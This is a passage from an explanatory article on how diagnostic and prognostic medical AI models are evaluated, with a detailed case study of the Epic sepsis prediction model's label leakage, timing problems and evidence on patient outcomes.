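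Calibration and discrimination can fail together. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), researchers built models to identify chronic kidney disease in a dataset where 62.5% of people had it, then tested them on hospital records where 23.7% did. The predicted probabilities were far too high, as expected from van Amsterdam's argument. Discrimination also fell, from an AUROC of 1.00 on 61 test patients in the original dataset to 0.579 at best on the hospital records. The hospital didn't routinely record seven of the 24 predictors, so the researchers had filled them in with typical values from the original dataset, which carry no information about individual patients.

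The researchers call the change in prevalence the most direct cause of the poor calibration. It can't be the only cause, because the average gap between predicted and observed risk was 68 percentage points even for that best model. If a model starts out well calibrated, a fall in prevalence from 62.5% to 23.7% can produce an average gap of at most 39 points.

So van Amsterdam's argument is more useful for interpreting a validation than for deciding what to measure. It isn't safe to skip calibration just because a model is prognostic. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) recommends working out case by case how the data arise and what is likely to change. This takes more effort than checking whether a model is diagnostic or prognostic, but it should be more reliable.

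### Comparing AUROCs across the two kinds

*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,063 studies and classed 694 as prognostic and 283 as diagnostic. Among the studies that reported an AUROC, the pooled value was 0.89 for diagnostic models and 0.83 for prognostic ones. The paper suggests that recognising an existing condition is easier than predicting a future event.

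That is probably true, but it doesn't mean that the diagnostic models are better, because the two groups are used to answer different questions about different patients. One diagnostic task was detecting a particular gene mutation in a brain tumour from a scan, for which the pooled AUROC was 0.91. One prognostic task was predicting whether epilepsy surgery would stop a patient's seizures, for which it was 0.73. A surgeon can't use the mutation models to predict the outcome of epilepsy surgery, even though their AUROC is higher.

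The highest achievable AUROC also differs between the two tasks, because a good enough test could in principle establish a diagnosis with certainty, but not a prognosis. In the risk-factor example, the model with an AUROC of 0.66 already gave everyone the correct risk given the predictors it used, so it could rank people better only with more information.

The averages are also a poor guide to any single model. Ghimire and colleagues attribute 98.6% of the variation between studies to real differences rather than chance, and estimate that the AUROC in a new setting could plausibly range from 0.68 to 0.94. They rated 962 of the 1,063 studies at high risk of bias and the rest as unclear. Studies with an AUROC below 0.70 were suspiciously rare, which may mean researchers tend not to publish weak results. Only 36% of the studies reported calibration, so if users of a prognostic model mainly need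 accurate probabilities, most studies omitted the result those users need.

### From accurate predictions to better care

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, including van Smeden, write in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) that no AUROC is high enough to show that a model is useful. They want researchers to also report a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit, which counts the patients a model correctly selects for treatment and subtracts a penalty for those it selects wrongly. The penalty depends on the risk at which treatment becomes worthwhile. If doctors would treat at a 10% risk, they accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, so each unnecessary treatment subtracts one ninth of a point from the score.

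If the test with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have the disease, treating those who test positive has a net benefit of 160 − 80/9, or about 151. Treating everyone has a net benefit of 200 − 800/9, or about 111, so the test helps. But if the treatment is so harmless that doctors would give it at a 2% risk, each unnecessary treatment counts for only 1/49 instead of 1/9. The net benefit is then about 158 with the test and 184 if everyone is treated, so doctors would do better to ignore the test, even though its AUROC is still 0.85.

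Net benefit is still a calculation of what would happen if doctors acted on the model. With prognostic models, acting on the prediction can also change the outcome. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects, so it treats only those a model predicts will live longest. In practice, these are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital treats the wrong patients.

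The AUROC wouldn't reveal the mistake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 100 patients with each type of tumour. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 70 survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40 survive with it and 20 without. When the hospital treats everyone, the model's AUROC is 0.65. When the hospital follows the model, 20 more patients die and the AUROC rises to 0.75, because more of the patients the model predicted would die sooner now die within six months.

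Calibration would change, since the model predicted 40% survival for a group in which 20% now survive. But it would also change if the model had led doctors to save lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that, in the simple setting they analyse, a model that is well calibrated before and after doctors start using it hasn't changed any outcomes, and so wasn't useful for deciding on treatment. This problem mostly doesn't affect diagnostic models because they estimate whether a patient has a condition now, although a doctor's response to the estimate can still help or harm the patient.

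An impact study tests this directly by comparing patients whose doctors use the model with similar patients whose doctors don't, ideally with the groups assigned at random. Ghimire and colleagues found no impact studies among the 1,063 neurosurgery studies they reviewed.

Products on the market have had little more testing of this kind. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link 34 of the 1,357 to a registered trial. Three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or quality of life, while 28 used diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

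The true number of trials is probably higher. Abulibdeh and colleagues found registered trials through links in the FDA's summary pages, so they could have missed trials that began after a device was authorised. They also acknowledge that they missed some unregistered studies and had no comparison with devices that don't use AI, which may have been tested just as rarely. The three devices were counted because they were evaluated on such outcomes, whether or not patients did better with them. The FDA's list had grown to about 1,600 devices by September 2026, according to Mesko (2026) in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

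## What goes wrong when a medical AI tool is taken for the wrong kind?

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to infection damages its own organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before sepsis begins. Epic Systems, an American company that sells health record software, released a model for this purpose in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model's first version is probably the best-studied case of a medical AI tool that hospitals used to forecast a condition but that mostly detected sepsis that doctors already suspected.

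### The first Epic model

The first version is a logistic regression. Every 20 minutes during a hospital stay, it converts the patient's record into a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert if the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested this version in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre, where the threshold was 6. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of those stays.

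They took the highest score from each stay, first using all the scores and then only those from before certain events:

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases that reached the threshold | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

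The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate test (which can show that organs are short of oxygen).

The 0.87 doesn't show that the model can forecast sepsis, because it includes scores from after sepsis had begun. The 0.62 isn't a fair test of forecasting either. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, clinicians had ordered at least one of the four before the patient met the criteria, and when scores from after those orders were excluded, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

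The university's news article, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), wrongly describes the AUROC of 0.62 as the AI being correct 62% of the time. The AUROC measures how often the model gives a higher score to the patient with sepsis in a pair where only one patient has it. At Michigan's threshold, the model would have flagged 38% of the sepsis cases before they met the criteria.

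Kamran and colleagues describe the problem as one of timing and don't mention diagnostic and prognostic models. In van Smeden's terms, hospitals were using the model for prognosis, but most of its accuracy came from detecting sepsis that was already present or that clinicians already suspected. Even calling the model diagnostic is generous, because a diagnostic model is only useful if it tells doctors something they don't already know.

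### How suspicion gets into a model

Kamran and colleagues attribute part of the problem to label leakage. A doctor who orders antibiotics has usually noticed something, so the order reflects the doctor's judgement, and a model can learn to copy that judgement from the record.

Suppose doctors order antibiotics for 80 of 100 patients who later meet the criteria for sepsis, and for 200 of 1,000 patients who never do. A model that only checks for an antibiotic order has an AUROC of 0.80. It uses no data about the patients' bodies, and it gives every patient the same score until a doctor places the order. But a researcher who tested it on all data from before the onset of sepsis would still report an AUROC of 0.80.

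Epic's first version used antibiotics as a predictor. Removing that predictor might not have been enough. The AUROC was 0.55 when Kamran and colleagues kept only scores from before the first antibiotics or fluids, but it was lowest, at 0.53, when they kept only scores from before the blood culture order.

Some of the fall may have occurred because the model had less data early in the stay. Patients with sepsis typically had 22 orders in their record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when they met the criteria. To check this explanation, Kamran and colleagues divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by number of orders. In every group the model did worse before the first sign of suspicion, although the gap was smaller for patients with more data. They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC fell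 from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47.

So a model without access to the orders lost 0.09, and Epic's lost 0.15. On a crude reading, more than half of Epic's loss comes from having less and earlier data, and the rest from the model's reliance on clinicians. This weakens the case that leakage was the main problem, but it doesn't make the model any more useful, because its scores were uninformative at the only time when doctors could have learned something new from them.

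A study of emergency departments supports the same conclusion. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) also tested the first version, using 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023. The median warning time was zero minutes, so about half of the alerts came no earlier than the sepsis itself. Many people with sepsis already have it when they arrive at an emergency department, which is too late to forecast it.

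Leakage can be cruder than this. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) criticises models that predict events during a hospital stay from diagnostic codes staff finalise only after discharge. For models that predict death in hospital, one of those codes is "brain death". *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) describes many models that identify kidney disease from the same laboratory tests doctors use to define it. Such a model can be useful for sorting records, but its high AUROC is no evidence that it can detect the disease early.

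### The second Epic model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, which combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 95 healthcare organisations were using the second version in August 2025, while more than 100 still used the original.

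Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, including Michigan's. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for scores from before the patient met the criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 for scores from before clinicians' first relevant order. When the second version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the health system. The first version did worse on the same patients in all four systems. This is an improvement, although staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours.

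Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, trained the second version on records from Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They then ran it on 198,494 visits without showing anyone the scores, and compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Median time from arrival to onset |
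|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and training this model | 2.9% | 0.89 | 4.1 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 5.8 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 1.7 hours |

Dutta and colleagues also repeated Kamran's test and reported no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis. This offers only limited reassurance, because two of their three definitions date the onset of sepsis by the order for a culture or antibiotics, so excluding scores from after those orders removes very little. When they kept only the scores from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision rose, possibly because this analysis covered sicker patients, so the fall is hard to interpret. Wong and colleagues' test is better evidence because they ran both versions on the same patients.

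In both studies, the model is partly learning to predict what doctors will do, and better timing can't fix that. When researchers apply Sepsis-3 to patient records, they count a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model flags a patient whose sepsis clinicians missed, the alert therefore counts as a false alarm.

### Did patients do better?

After Kamran's study came out, an Epic spokesperson told the trade publication Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations had studied the same model with different workflows. The spokesperson said these organisations had reported 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis, and antibiotics given about 40 minutes sooner with no increase in their use. These claims concern the first version of the model.

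The reply has some merit, because Kamran and colleagues measured how well the model ranked patients, not what happened to them. An alert about sepsis already present can still help if a busy doctor hasn't acted on it. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* describes a randomised study of emergency patients at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland. The first version may well have helped as a prompt there while being useless for forecasting sepsis in Michigan.

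The 44% is much weaker evidence. Dutta and colleagues point out that it comes from a before-and-after study that used billing codes to identify sepsis, and that staff may have recorded more mild cases once the hospital was focusing on sepsis. Suppose 20 of 100 patients with a sepsis code died before the change. If staff then give the code to 50 more patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive, 20 of 150 die. The odds of death fall by 38% even though the same number of patients die.

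*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) is also a before-and-after study. It covers 101,138 hospital stays in one health system, where clinicians began to see the model's scores in August 2024. The abstract doesn't specify which version of the model produced the scores. Afterwards, 1.21% of patients died in hospital, compared with the 1.82% that the researchers' models predicted from earlier records. Antibiotic use was also lower than expected.

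That is a third fewer deaths from all causes, which is hard to believe. Kamran and colleagues say that sepsis contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, so the alerts would have had to prevent nearly all of those. More likely, something else also changed, such as the kind of patients the hospital admitted. The second period lasted only four months, from late August to late December. There is randomised evidence that Epic's model can get antibiotics to patients sooner, but none of these studies is good evidence that either version saves lives.

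### Looking backwards from the diagnosis

Researchers can also mistake one kind of model for the other when they design a study. *Artificial intelligence-based prognostic modeling in temporomandibular disorders and chronic orofacial pain* (Al-Harthy, 2026) reviewed AI for disorders of the jaw joint and long-lasting facial pain. Al-Harthy's search found 301 records, but only 11 studies had a definite prognostic aim. Many others described their models as "predictive" although their data were cross-sectional, and he would class those models as diagnostic.

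In one study van Smeden discusses, Yıldız and colleagues compared 125 patients who had a jaw disorder with 103 people who didn't, and got an AUROC of 0.94. The top predictor was pain intensity, but that doesn't help a patient who wants to know whether the pain will last.

Lee and colleagues compared patients who had been in pain for less than six months with those in pain for longer, and found that sleep problems predicted chronic pain. But six months of pain can also cause sleep problems. To find out which came first, they would have had to follow the patients with recent pain over time. Al Turkestani and colleagues did follow 74 patients with arthritis of the jaw joint for two to three years. Their model's AUROC was only 0.72, but it measured how well the model predicted the course of the disease.

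Older records don't necessarily solve the problem. In a common design, researchers take patients with a diagnosis, go back a fixed time, say three months, and compare their records from then with those of healthy people. This doesn't show that the resulting model can predict the disease three months ahead, though researchers may report that it does. Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Temporal bias in case-control design*. Nobody can use the model only on people who are three months from a diagnosis, because nobody knows who they are.

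Yuan and colleagues demonstrated this with childbirth, using insurance records of 30,000 women who gave birth in 2015 and 30,000 who didn't. They trained models on one month of records from three months before the birth, when the women were about six months pregnant. The models did well on other women's records from the same stage, but far worse when used to predict from everyone's January records who would give birth that year. They had learned to diagnose pregnancy. Most women who gave birth between October and December were not yet pregnant in January, or only just, so the models confidently classed them as women who wouldn't give birth.

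Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that childbirth is an extreme example, because few diseases begin so abruptly. But the experiment also shows that a better algorithm doesn't fix the problem. A neural network beat logistic regression in the artificial test but did worse in the realistic one. It does help to start from a date known in advance, such as 1 January or a patient's fiftieth birthday, and look forward from there. Models that Yuan and colleagues trained this way had middling accuracy, which is about what one should expect when many of the women aren't pregnant yet on the starting date.

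### When monitoring never stops

The distinction is hardest to apply when a model monitors a patient continuously. Odrobina (2024), in *Clinical Predictive Modeling of Heart Failure*, calls the division between present and future "inconvenient" here. Some people with heart failure send in their weight and other measurements from home every day so that staff can notice when they are about to get suddenly worse. The pressure in the artery to the lungs can start to rise about twenty days before such a patient has to go to hospital. An alarm during that time is both a diagnosis of a decline that has already begun and a prognosis of a hospital admission. Odrobina prefers to call the process "recurrent diagnostics", and would separate diagnosis from prognosis by whether signs of the predicted condition are already present.

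Sepsis researchers don't agree on the label either. Wong and colleagues call their study prognostic and Dutta and colleagues call theirs diagnostic, although both groups tested the second version of Epic's model and published in the same journal within six weeks of each other.

One can reply that each score still has a moment of prediction, and researchers can give it a target and a horizon. A score at 2 p.m. could be the risk that the patient will meet the Sepsis-3 criteria by 10 p.m. The next score would have the same target and a horizon that ends a little later. Odrobina himself describes such moving windows, and mentions a system that used the past 80 days of a patient's weight to predict the next 14 days.

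Taking a tool for the wrong kind can change the results of its evaluation. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version, without local training, on 31,951 hospital stays. They first used a single score per stay, as most researchers do. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86. But doctors can't know when those eight hours begin. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one.

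The choice of method doesn't always matter this much. Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 with an eight-hour horizon, perhaps because they had trained the model locally. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues tested a different sepsis model on German intensive care patients. Its AUROC was 0.67 when they assessed its predictions continuously and 0.61 when they used one prediction from six hours before onset.

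The reply is not enough when nobody can say when the disease began. Odrobina notes that the onset of a decline in heart failure can take hours or days, or be impossible to determine. Kamran and colleagues left out a few patients because they couldn't tell when the sepsis began. Even when the onset can be timed, the result depends on the definition used. At Mass General Brigham, the median onset was 1.7 hours after arrival under one definition and 5.8 hours under another, so a score three hours after arrival could be too late under the first definition but still a forecast under the second.

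Researchers can avoid this by predicting something with a clear date, such as admission to intensive care or death. But admission depends on doctors' decisions and free beds, and both events may come long after treatment would have done the most good. When a disease has no clear beginning, calling a score a diagnosis or a prognosis is partly a matter of convention, and developers can at best state which convention they used.

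### What to ask about a tool

The twelve questions in the 2022 article are mostly about how researchers built and tested a model. A doctor or hospital manager who is looking at a new tool could start with these:

- What is the score the probability of, and by when? It may not be a probability at all. At Mass General Brigham, a score of 60 from Epic's model didn't mean a 60% risk of sepsis.
- When will staff see the score, and what will they already know or suspect by then?
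- Does the model use anything that staff do because they suspect the disease, such as ordering a test? If so, how well does it work before they do it?
- Did the researchers follow people forward from a date that anyone could have known at the time, or count back from the diagnosis?
- What will staff do differently because of the score, and does that suit a disease that is already present or one that is still to come?
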